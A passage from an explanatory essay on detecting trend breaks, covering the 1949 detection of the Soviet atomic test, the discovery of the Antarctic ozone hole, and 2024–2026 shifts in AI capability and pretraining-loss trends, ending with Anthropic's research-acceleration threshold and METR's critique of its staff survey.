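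The analysts argued mainly that the Soviet Union had too little good uranium ore, based on pre-war geological surveys. They also had evidence against this. By January 1947 a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, while the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure can separate uranium metal from its ore, and nobody had a non-nuclear use for so much of it. In June 1947 a CIA report said the shipments pointed to two plutonium reactors, but concluded that the Soviets lacked the ore to run them. In fact they were already mining usable ore in the Urals. Like the Israeli analysts of 1973, the office let its theory override evidence that should have made it doubt the theory.

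### Looking for the explosion itself

Lewis Strauss joined the new Atomic Energy Commission in 1947 and wanted to know what the army was doing to detect Soviet tests. Observers had found fallout from American tests thousands of miles away, according to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*, so long-range detection looked feasible. Strauss feared an "atomic Pearl Harbor", writes Burr (2009), whose collection of declassified documents is the main source for what followed. In September 1947 the army's chief of staff, Dwight Eisenhower, made the air force responsible for detection. The air force created a secret office, AFOAT-1, which developed its methods partly by using debris from American tests. An interim network was operating routinely by the spring of 1949, a few months before the Soviet test.

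On 3 September 1949 a weather aircraft flew from Japan to Alaska with filter papers that caught dust from the air. Technicians checked the papers with a Geiger counter and found radioactivity. This was the monitoring network's 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111. The network could be sensitive because an alert only started a closer examination and did not commit anyone to a declaration.

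The closer examination was radiochemistry. When uranium or plutonium nuclei split, they leave a mixture of radioactive isotopes in known proportions, and each isotope decays at its own fixed rate. Chemists separate the elements on the filter and measure how much radiation each isotope gives off. Let $r_0$ be the ratio of the activities of two isotopes just after an explosion and $r$ the ratio on the filter. The age of the debris is then

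$$t = \frac{\ln(r_0/r)}{\lambda_1 - \lambda_2}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\ln 2}{\text{half-life}}$$

For example, molybdenum-99 has a half-life of 2.75 days and barium-140 has one of 12.75 days. If the ratio of molybdenum-99 to barium-140 has fallen to a tenth of its starting value, the debris is about 12 days old. A 10% error in measuring the ratio changes this estimate by only half a day.

The same method can distinguish a bomb from a reactor accident. All the isotopes from a bomb form at the same moment, so every pair gives the same age. A reactor produces them over weeks or months. The short-lived ones decay during that time while the long-lived ones build up, so different pairs give different ages.

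AFOAT-1 had its contractor, Tracerlab, analyse the debris and Los Alamos, the government's bomb laboratory, analyse a separate sample. The British, whose next routine flight was not due until 14 September, sent up special flights after the Americans warned them that the air mass would pass north of Scotland. The US navy found fission products in rainwater it had been collecting in Alaska and Washington since April. Meteorologists traced the winds backwards to an explosion between 27 and 29 August. AFOAT-1 dated the explosion to between 27 and 30 August and identified the device as a plutonium bomb.

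Some officials still doubted it, among them the defence secretary, Louis Johnson, who suspected a reactor accident. The air force therefore put its evidence before a panel that included Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the building of the American bomb. The covering memorandum in the U.S. Air Force's *Long Range Detection of Atomic Explosions* (1949) encloses AFOAT-1's technical report of 19 September and the panel's letter supporting it, dated the next day. The panel members knew what bomb debris looked like and had not run the detection network, so their agreement was hard to dismiss.

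On 23 September, 25 days after the test and 20 days after the flight, Truman (1949) announced in *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test* that the United States had evidence of a recent atomic explosion in the Soviet Union. He did not say when the explosion had happened or how the United States had detected it. According to History News Network, the White House wanted to speak before Moscow could boast of the bomb.

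### Why a bad forecast did not prevent detection

The CIA's forecast was wrong by almost four years, while the first evidence of the test reached the air force in five days. Analysts forecasting the bomb had to estimate things the Soviets were hiding, such as their ore, their engineering and what their spies had stolen. AFOAT-1 could detect the test from just one consequence of the explosion that the Soviets could not hide.

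The two kinds of work were so separate that the same agency briefly contradicted itself. On 9 September, in a document that Foreign Policy describes, Hillenkoetter reported "an abnormal radio-active contamination" in the North Pacific to Truman. Eleven days later his own estimates office issued another paper giving mid-1953 as the most probable date of the first Soviet bomb. Burr attributes this to the office having little contact with scientific intelligence. In October Hillenkoetter maintained to Congress that the error was only "a few months" until the committee's chairman read the estimates aloud.

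A forecast can still do harm by persuading people that a detector isn't urgent. If the air force had planned its network around the most probable date, it could reasonably have waited until 1952 to start regular flights. The British estimate of January 1951 was closer, but a network timed for it would also have been too late. It makes more sense to have a detector ready by the earliest plausible date, especially when the forecast is based on little evidence.

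Detection also came too late for some purposes, because a bomb programme has already succeeded by the time of a test. The calcium shipments could have given the United States more than two years' notice, although with less certainty.

### The ozone record at Halley

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Scientists measure it in Dobson units (DU); 300 DU, a typical amount, would form a layer three millimetres thick at sea-level pressure. In the 1970s chemists found that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone. Models predicted that the damage would first appear about 40 kilometres up, where there is little ozone, so total ozone would fall by only about 1% per decade.

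The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone from the ground at its Halley station since 1956. Jonathan Shanklin joined the survey in 1977 and began working through about ten years of unprocessed readings. For an open day, he compared recent values with old ones, expecting to reassure the public that spray cans were harmless. He found instead that ozone in October, early in the Antarctic spring, was lower than it had been in earlier years.

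Shanklin's superior, Joseph Farman, was not convinced. As Shanklin told Norton (1999), in *Jon Shanklin*, Farman thought October values were unreliable because they depended on when the spring warming arrived, and earlier work had identified autumn as the best season for spotting a trend. This was a reasonable statistical argument. If October averages normally scatter by 30 DU, and ozone suddenly falls by 30 DU and stays at the lower level, Page's test would need about six Octobers to detect the change at a rate of one false alarm per century. But Farman's argument also directed attention to autumn, when there was almost no trend to find.

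The team also had to rule out a faulty instrument. In the southern summer of 1981–82 Shanklin took a second spectrophotometer to Halley and ran it alongside the old one for two weeks. The hut had room for only one, so the other stood outside on the snow at about −12 °C. Once he had corrected the new instrument for temperature, the two agreed. In November 1984 he wrote a draft showing that the October decline was systematic, and this finally persuaded his colleagues. He thought the long backlog of data had helped, because people who process data as they arrive tend to compare each year with the last and can miss a slow decline.

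In May 1985, *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin) reported the fall in spring ozone and proposed that chlorine from CFCs was responsible. By 1984 the ozone layer over Halley in spring was about two-thirds of its earlier thickness, according to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*. *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone* (Solomon, Garcia and colleagues) dates the start of the decline in the Halley record to about 1975. On that dating, detection took about ten years, although the change was probably too small to establish for the first few of them.

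### What NASA did with the low readings

NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had been mapping ozone since 1978. In the popular story, its computers deleted the low readings over Antarctica, and NASA found the hole only when it went back to the data after the British paper. Teaching material still includes versions of this story, such as Lawrence Hall of Science's *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, in which scientists instruct the computer to "ignore" readings outside the expected range.

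*Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (IMS Bulletin, 1990) includes a letter from Richard McPeters, who headed NASA's ozone processing team, correcting the story that the software threw data out. The software flagged any reading below 180 DU as possibly wrong but kept it. McPeters traced the myth to a colleague who had not been directly involved in the processing and gave a wrong answer on television.

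*The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) explains the technical reason for the flag. The satellite instrument measured ultraviolet light scattered back from the atmosphere. The software converted this into an amount of ozone by comparing it with 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height, which covered totals from 200 to 650 DU. The calculation was unreliable far outside that range, so a reading of 150 DU was more doubtful than one of 300. The instrument also made about 50 million measurements a year, and some were bound to be bad.

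Computers were slow and NASA had no digital links for moving the data, so processing ran about nine months behind. The team reached the readings for October 1983 in June or July 1984 and noticed a sudden jump in the number of flagged readings. It suspected a fault in the satellite, which was years past its design life, but soon ruled that out. It compared the readings with the only Antarctic ground data it had for that month, from the American station at the South Pole. The station reported about 300 DU where the satellite showed less than 180.

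The station's readings were wrong because its operators had measured on the wrong wavelengths. But the team had long trusted the station's data, and it had no Halley readings to compare because the British did not send theirs to the world archive. The team grew more confident after October 1984, when the station sent that spring's readings directly and they agreed with the satellite's. In December the team submitted an abstract for a conference in Prague the following August, but the British paper came out before the conference. Pawan Bhartia told Hansen that his presentation in Prague was the first to show how large the affected area was (*Discovering the ozone hole*, 2012).

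The NASA accounts come from people defending their own work, and Farman disputed part of them. He recalled that the software had flagged about 70% of the October data and "no-one was looking at it". However, the NASA team sent its abstract five months before the British paper appeared, which supports NASA's account on this point. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt used to tell the popular story himself, but in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017) he reaches a similar view and blames poor communication between research groups.

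The dates also show that processing took eight or nine months, checking about five or six, and the wait for the conference another eight. The flag itself added almost no delay. In 1983 it helped by drawing attention to the change, but it could not have done so earlier, because it marked only values below 180 DU and a fall from 300 to 200 DU would not have triggered it. It worked like Shewhart's control chart, which catches a large sudden fault but misses a slow drift.

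According to UKRI, Deloitte estimated in 2015 that the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to limit CFCs, would have come five to ten years later without the British discovery. That delay seems too long, because NASA had its own result by December 1984. Gavin Schmidt thinks other groups would have found the hole soon enough to affect the negotiations in a similar way.

### Differences in design

AFOAT-1 decided in advance which physical signature to look for. Nothing in nature puts fresh fission products into the air in the proportions a bomb does, so one good filter was enough to show that a bomb had exploded. With noisier data, Page's test might take years to detect a change. Few changes have such a clear signature, and any AI measure would be much noisier. NASA's team, by contrast, had 21 descriptions of normal ozone and none of a hole, and the theory of the time predicted ozone loss at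 the wrong altitude.

Choosing a signature to watch for works only if somebody has imagined the change. Nobody had imagined the ozone hole, and the British Antarctic Survey found it because it had kept making the same measurement at Halley for almost 30 years. Such records are easy to cut, and in the early 1980s the survey considered ending the Halley ozone measurements to save money because nothing seemed to be changing.

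Responsibility for unusual readings was also clearer in the atomic case. After Eisenhower's order, it was obvious where to send a radioactive filter. When Shanklin wrote to NASA on 10 October 1983 to ask whether satellites confirmed his low ozone values, his letter went to a centre in Virginia that worked with balloons and rockets. Staff there passed it to a colleague who measured ozone, and there is no record that it reached the satellite team in Maryland. That team could not have answered in 1983, because it had not processed the data, but with the letter it would have known in mid-1984 that a second instrument agreed with the satellite.

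Both groups sought independent confirmation, but NASA had only one comparison, and a disagreement between two instruments doesn't show which one is wrong. In 1949 four sets of analysts had debris from several places, so one faulty sample would have stood out. There was also more evidence from Antarctica. A Japanese scientist had reported low values from Syowa station at a conference in 1984, but the report drew little notice. The South Pole's longer record contained the decline too. *Total ozone decrease at South Pole, Antarctica, 1964–1985* (Komhyr, Grass and Leonard, 1986) showed that ozone there had fallen by roughly 20% since the mid-1960s, most of all in October and November. A comparison with that record, instead of with one faulty season, would have supported the satellite's readings.

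Flagging each doubtful reading was sensible, but the rule for outliers also needed to cover what happens when flags cluster. If unrelated errors spoil 1% of readings, 1,000 readings over Antarctica should produce about 10 flags, and 30 would be almost impossible by chance. A cluster means the flags have a common cause, in the instrument, the software or the atmosphere. The rule could then require a named person to ask every station in the region for its data by a fixed date, and to release the flagged values with a warning. NASA's staff noticed the cluster in 1984 but investigated it largely among themselves.

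The team had seen a similar pattern before. Kleespies (2015), in *Discovering the ozone hole*, recalls making a map in early 1978 of where the software had failed on readings from an older satellite. The failures caused by implausibly low ozone were mostly over Antarctica. Senior scientists discussed the map for most of an hour without resolving the matter. Kleespies considers the pattern an early sign of ozone destruction, but this is doubtful because the readings dated from 1970 and 1971, before the decline at Halley began. The failures may have shown only that the standard profiles fit Antarctica poorly. But if someone had followed that up, the team could have extended the profiles below 200 DU, years before the October 1983 readings arrived.

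## Breaks in the trend lines of AI progress, 2024 and 2026

NASA's ozone software was unreliable outside the range of its standard profiles. Tests of AI systems also have a limited range, because scores stop rising once models answer nearly every question correctly. Two measures introduced in 2025 extend that range by combining many tests or tasks, and both show AI progress speeding up in 2024. In November 2026, OpenAI released internal figures that suggest another change, starting in February of that year. Each change looks like a *trend break*, a point where the slope of a measured trend changes and stays changed.

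### The Epoch Capabilities Index and the time horizon

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, bases its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) on 59 benchmarks (standard tests) and reports it for 264 models. A plain average of the scores would be useless, since models from 2023 would fail most of the newest tests and the newest models get nearly full marks on the old ones. Epoch instead gives each model $m$ a single capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $a_b$, and looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores:

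$$\text{score}_{m,b} \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. If the slope is 0.2, a model five points more capable scores 73%, and one five points less capable scores 27%. Benchmarks run on both older and newer models connect the two ends of the scale. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested this method on synthetic data in the simulation described in the first section.

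Epoch AI fits all its scores together, so a model's score can change long after its release. Meta's Llama 3-70B had a score of 119.1 in late 2025 and 122.6 by mid-2026, although the model was the same.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete. Skilled people attempt each task, mostly in software, and METR takes the average time of the successful attempts as the task's length $t$. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

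$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/H)^{\beta}}$$

Here $\beta$ describes how quickly success falls off on longer tasks, and $H$ is the model's 50% *time horizon*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the METR researchers behind the measure, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon is 4 hours and 50 minutes. That is the time a skilled person needs for such a task, and the model may take far less.

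The growth of the time horizon is more reliable than its exact value. METR treats the times humans need for each task as exact, although some rest on few attempts and others are estimates because nobody completed the task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allows for this uncertainty. A plausible systematic error moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. An error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope. The slope could change, however, if METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people.

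Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always make tasks harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that it does. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through that range in roughly 2023 and 2024, which could have exaggerated their progress in those years. This can't explain fast growth after 2024, when models had reached the harder tasks.

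### The break of 2024

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which write out many steps of working before they answer. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since that release, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

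Any trend line fits past data better if it is allowed to bend, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well different curves predicted later results. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve, including a single straight line and several accelerating ones, to the data up to a given date. It compared each curve's forecasts with the models that came later, then repeated the test with later cut-off dates. On three of the four measures (the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests), the best forecasts generally came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then progress two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure, so the evidence that progress accelerated is stronger than the evidence for how much.

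The fourth measure used WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A single straight line predicted these scores best. Epoch suggests that developers had not aimed their RL at such restricted conditions, but also notes that only about a year of scores predates reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably. Given this result, the acceleration may not apply widely. The three measures that showed it concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and RL works best.

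The ECI and METR's time horizons also support each other less than they seem to, because Epoch AI includes the time horizons among the ECI's benchmarks.

The date of the 2024 break is uncertain. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that growth in the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, and that growth in the time horizon sped up by 40% in October. One model's score may have contributed to the April date. That analysis's data list Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024 with a score of 132.3. The later table lists two versions, one from May with a score of 127.2 and one from September with 132.7. Moving the high score from May to September flattens the trend over the summer and tends to make the estimated break later.

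A break in the industry's best score may come from one company. nostalgebraist (2024) argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of notes that continued into 2026, that the acceleration of 2024 came from OpenAI. On this account, OpenAI's models overtook the others and for a time set nearly all the records, while Anthropic's kept improving at their earlier rate until late 2025. If so, an analyst tracking each company separately could have seen a clearer break in OpenAI's scores than in the combined series.

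### How long recognition took

METR was the first to raise the possibility of an acceleration. In March 2025, its original paper on time horizons reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that the pace might have picked up in 2024. The evidence for a faster pace came from only about six models, so METR kept seven months as its headline figure. Epoch launched the ECI that autumn and reported the 90% acceleration in December. After revising its task set in January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of about four months for models from 2024 onward, or three for models from 2025 alone. Horizons grow 3.3-fold in a year if they double every seven months, and eightfold if they double every four.

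If the break came in September 2024, the first suspicion came six months later and Epoch's finding 15 months later. If it came in April, both delays were five months longer. These delays are long but not unreasonable. In the first section's worked example, a change from 15 to 22 points a year took about 20 months to detect, and a change from 6 to 14 is only slightly larger. Also, neither the ECI nor the time horizon existed when the break occurred, so much of the signal was uncollected, in the first section's terms.

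Observers could see the one-off jump before they could see that the trend had steepened. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, eight points above the best Claude model from two months earlier. But one model's jump does not show that later models will keep improving faster.

### One model and two slopes: Claude Mythos Preview

By the spring of 2026 many people were watching for the next break. On 7 April, two months after releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, showed about six months' progress in those two months.

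Anthropic's estimate of how much the trend had steepened depended on where the bend was placed. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. With the bend at Opus 4.6, ten weeks later, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.3. The second calculation has almost no data on the steep part except Mythos Preview. Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which was back on the old trend.

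Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* set out four explanations that spring. First, the result could be a fluke, or Anthropic catching up after lagging on the ECI. Second, Anthropic could have increased its training compute (the amount of calculation used in training) faster than it could sustain. The model cost about five times as much to use, which suggested that it was about five times as large. Third, models could be learning general skills that carry over to ever longer tasks. Fourth, AI tools could have made Anthropic's researchers much faster. Todd found the fluke and the large training run most plausible, but did not rule out the others.

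Outside estimates of Mythos Preview's score on Epoch's public scale were not independent evidence. They put the model at about 161, close to the existing trend, which made the two indices seem inconsistent, but a reader pointed out to Todd that the estimate was converted from Anthropic's own scores. Todd had also heard that Anthropic had anchored its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made its numbers too high. The time horizon could not settle the question either, because Todd expected Mythos Preview to have a 50% horizon of about 40 hours and the longest task in METR's set took 30.

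Todd's test was whether the next one or two major releases would also be above trend. On Epoch AI's public index, they were not clearly above it. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in late April and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June. Epoch AI still describes the record since September 2024 as a straight line. On Anthropic's own index, later models gave more support for a lasting break.

The estimated slope still depended on which models were included. In November METR published a graph of Anthropic's index that showed the slope roughly doubling. In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew the graph with various models left out. Treating Mythos as a one-off jump followed by a new slope makes the later slope 1.63 times the old one. A line through only the Opus models and their apparent successors rises by nearly 35 points a year, which is steeper than the Mythos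 line, and the two would cross before long if both continued. dprkay also acknowledged that the whole pattern might be noise because the error bars are so wide.

### OpenAI's loss figures

While outsiders argued about Mythos Preview, OpenAI's unpublished figures contained a sharper change. In *pretraining*, the first of two main training stages, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Later training, including RL, teaches the resulting *base model* to follow instructions and solve problems. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly the base model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better.

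Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability that it gave to "chocolate". Over a text of $N$ tokens, with $p_i$ for the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

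A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. *Perplexity* is $e^L$, which would be 2 here, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. The loss is therefore also called log-perplexity.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the company's loss figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. All were measured on the same set of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. Pachocki wrote that the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

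Two days later METR's Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected straight lines to the figures, letting the data determine where they met. The lines met in February 2026. Before that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and afterwards by about 0.156, or 7.1 times as fast. Nine months at the new pace therefore brought as much improvement as more than five years at the old one. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct token grew by about 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it.

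The factor of seven is uncertain because the fit estimates a level, two slopes and a date from at most 13 points, only a few of which can be later than February. METR's own estimates range from four to ten depending on the method, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), published by the Swedish technology site Techkoll.

The flat part of the curve was also uneven. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and began to fall with GPT-5.3. But GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from February 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, which came out 14 months later. So OpenAI had reached a loss typical of the new regime by building a bigger model, a year before the fitted break.

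Some of the bend could come from the measurement. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how OpenAI divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so an uncorrected change would hide some early progress and make the later fall look steeper by comparison. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the test set is small, as OpenAI acknowledges. Later models may also do better because their training data are closer in time to the test code.

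Outsiders waited nine months for these figures, counting from February. The true delay was longer, because METR plots the models by release date and companies finish pretraining some time before release. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given a hint in the spring when he spoke publicly about a major new base model. But only OpenAI could measure the loss, so no one else could see the signal until the company chose to publish it.

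### Why did the loss fall faster?

The explanation with the largest implications is AI R&D acceleration, meaning faster progress because AI systems do part of the research. It fits the start of the break poorly, because the first models on the steep line came from work done in 2025 with weaker tools. Todd cites an estimate that even in spring 2026 AI multiplied researchers' output by about 1.6, which would speed up overall progress by a factor of only 1.2 because research also needs compute. That is too little to produce a sevenfold change. Pachocki himself expects the main effect later. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that he thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods, with AI contributing, could come as early as 2027. AI R&D acceleration is a more plausible explanation for the most recent models, which OpenAI built with much stronger tools.

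More compute probably explains part of the fall, judging by GPT-4.5. But each tenfold increase in compute normally reduces loss by less than the one before, so steady growth in compute should produce a gradually flattening curve. OpenAI would have needed a sudden and very large increase to produce this one.

Better training data could have a large effect without a larger training run. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on each combination of a public text collection and a published training recipe from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes 3.7 times. However, their models were many orders of magnitude smaller than OpenAI's, and they measured answers to fairly easy questions instead of loss. Changes in data also pose a problem specific to OpenAI's figures, because a model trained on a mix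 with more code will predict code better even if it improves much less at everything else.

The least dramatic explanation is a backlog of unused improvements. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept finding ordinary improvements that no successful large model yet used. In gw's account, once the company solved the scaling problem, it could apply all of them at once, along with chips it had been unable to use effectively. In about March 2026, close to the bend in the trend line, Brockman described the new base model, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw does not claim to be certain, but calls the backlog the hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

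The data are consistent with this explanation. On METR's fitted lines, the total fall from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to November 2026 is about 0.18, or 0.05 a year on average. A company that had improved steadily at that rate would have reached the same point without a break. But a backlog can only be released once, so if this explanation is right, the decline will soon slow.

Cotra and colleagues discuss what additional data would help with interpretation. Raschka would like to see the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis. The explanations could also be tested in several ways, most of which need figures that only OpenAI has.

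| Explanation | What should follow if it is right | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | All the models lie near one smooth curve of loss against compute | Training compute for each base model |
| Better data | Old methods with new data reproduce most of the fall; if the gain comes from extra code, loss on other text falls much less | Small training runs with old and new data; loss on several kinds of text |
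| Backlog of human research | The decline slows as OpenAI uses up its older ideas | Dates of the main improvements; loss of the next few models |
| AI-assisted research | The decline continues or steepens, and recent improvements trace back to work by AI systems | Records of who or what produced each improvement |

These explanations can all be partly true. A backlog combined with more compute seems the best-supported explanation for the start of the break, because it accounts for both the flat years and the fall.

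### Anthropic's curve and the capability indices

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* twelve days after OpenAI's release. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was nearly flat. This gives some support to the backlog explanation, because something available to the whole industry, such as better AI research tools, would probably have produced a more similar bend at both companies.

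The loss values are not comparable, because the companies measured them on different texts. Routine code is easier to predict than a novel, so a weaker model can have a lower loss on code than a stronger model has on a novel. Loss per token also depends on how a company divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same text equally well, with a loss of 0.2 per character. If one uses tokens of four characters on average and the other tokens of five, their losses per token will be 0.8 and 1.0. The slopes are not comparable either, because a given improvement in a model may reduce its loss on code more than on prose. Comparing the companies would require measuring loss per character on the same text.

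METR reports that the break in OpenAI's loss also has no corresponding bend in capability, as measured by the ECI or by METR's own broader index, the METR Capability Index (Techkoll). In 2024, by contrast, capability rose while pretraining loss barely changed. Lorica points out that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The difference came mostly from RL, which takes place after pretraining and so doesn't affect the pretraining loss. People who said around 2024 that pretraining had hit a wall were therefore largely right about OpenAI's pretraining, but it was wrong to conclude that AI progress had stalled.

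In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov used open-weight reasoning models to estimate how far base-model perplexity and ECI scores can diverge. Among models with equally good base-model perplexity, ECI scores rose 52% as fast as the best scores among all open-weight reasoning models (95% interval 35% to 75%). A capability index could therefore keep rising in a straight line if gains from pretraining sped up while gains from later training slowed.

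On 5 December METR's researchers offered a related explanation. Models also differ in how well they use many output tokens to work through a problem, and the capability indices don't limit how many they use. Progress in that skill could have kept scores rising when the loss was flat, and slower progress in it since February could have cancelled out the gains from pretraining. The researchers present this as a hypothesis, in a note that had less review than METR's full reports. The full title of METR's capability update from the previous month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Testing OpenAI's models from before and after February with the same limit on output tokens, to see whether the bend appears, would be one way to check the hypothesis.

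## Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research, 2026

Anthropic had promised to act if AI sped up its research, which gave it a practical reason to find out whether this had happened. The promise is part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the dangers the company expects from more capable models and how it will respond. In February 2026 Anthropic judged its models far from automating research, based mainly on a staff survey. In November it determined that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research.

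### What the threshold requires

The policy in force since July 2026 gives two ways to meet the threshold for automated research and development (R&D). Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes the first as a model able to replace the company's whole research and engineering staff without costing much more. The second concerns the pace of progress, and it is the one that mattered in November. Anthropic meets it when four things are true:

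1. It observes or expects two years' worth of baseline progress in a single year.
2. That pace is fast compared with two baselines: what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest extended progress it has actually seen without such help.
3. Automation of research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more compute.
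4. Continuing the trend seems likely to bring still greater acceleration.

The word "expects" in the first condition lets Anthropic decide before the evidence is complete. The second condition ties the baseline to a period before AI helped much. This avoids the problem described in the first section, where analysts who keep refitting a trend absorb the acceleration into the baseline. The third condition requires only plausibility, a low bar but probably the right one for an early warning.

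The policy also distinguishes doubled progress from doubled productivity, which would speed up progress by much less.

### A survey of sixteen people

By February, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous research had become too easy to be informative, so the company's risk report that month relied mainly on 16 employees' answers to questions about Claude Opus 4.6. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

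METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lists problems with Anthropic's staff survey. The lowest probability on offer was "<50%", so an employee who saw a 45% chance gave the same answer as one who saw no chance. Staff learned from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to rule a dangerous capability in or out, and in the key table Anthropic asked about abilities "we don't expect to see". Five of the sixteen participants still gave a higher probability at first, and Anthropic followed up only with those five. Four then changed to the lowest answer and one never answered the question directly, but Anthropic reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no.

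METR saw no sign that the follow-up conversations put strong pressure on anyone, though it had only summaries of them. The procedure would have been biased even if every conversation had been conducted fairly, because questioning only the people who gave worrying answers can lower the number of such answers but can't raise it.

METR also doubts that people can judge AI's effect on their own work. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster.

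A more basic objection was that Anthropic had asked about the wrong change. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could be far faster even though nobody had lost a job to a "drop-in replacement". An institution watching for replacement would miss this, much as Israeli analysts in 1973 missed Sadat's new plan while they waited for the aircraft his old one needed. METR recommended tracking measures that might move earlier, such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on research inputs.

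METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on evidence from outside the report. Its own tests supported that conclusion, as did months of public use without a credible account of the model automating a field of science. METR reviewed the report from 6 March to 27 April. Anthropic announced the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, but neither the report nor the review covered it.

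### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

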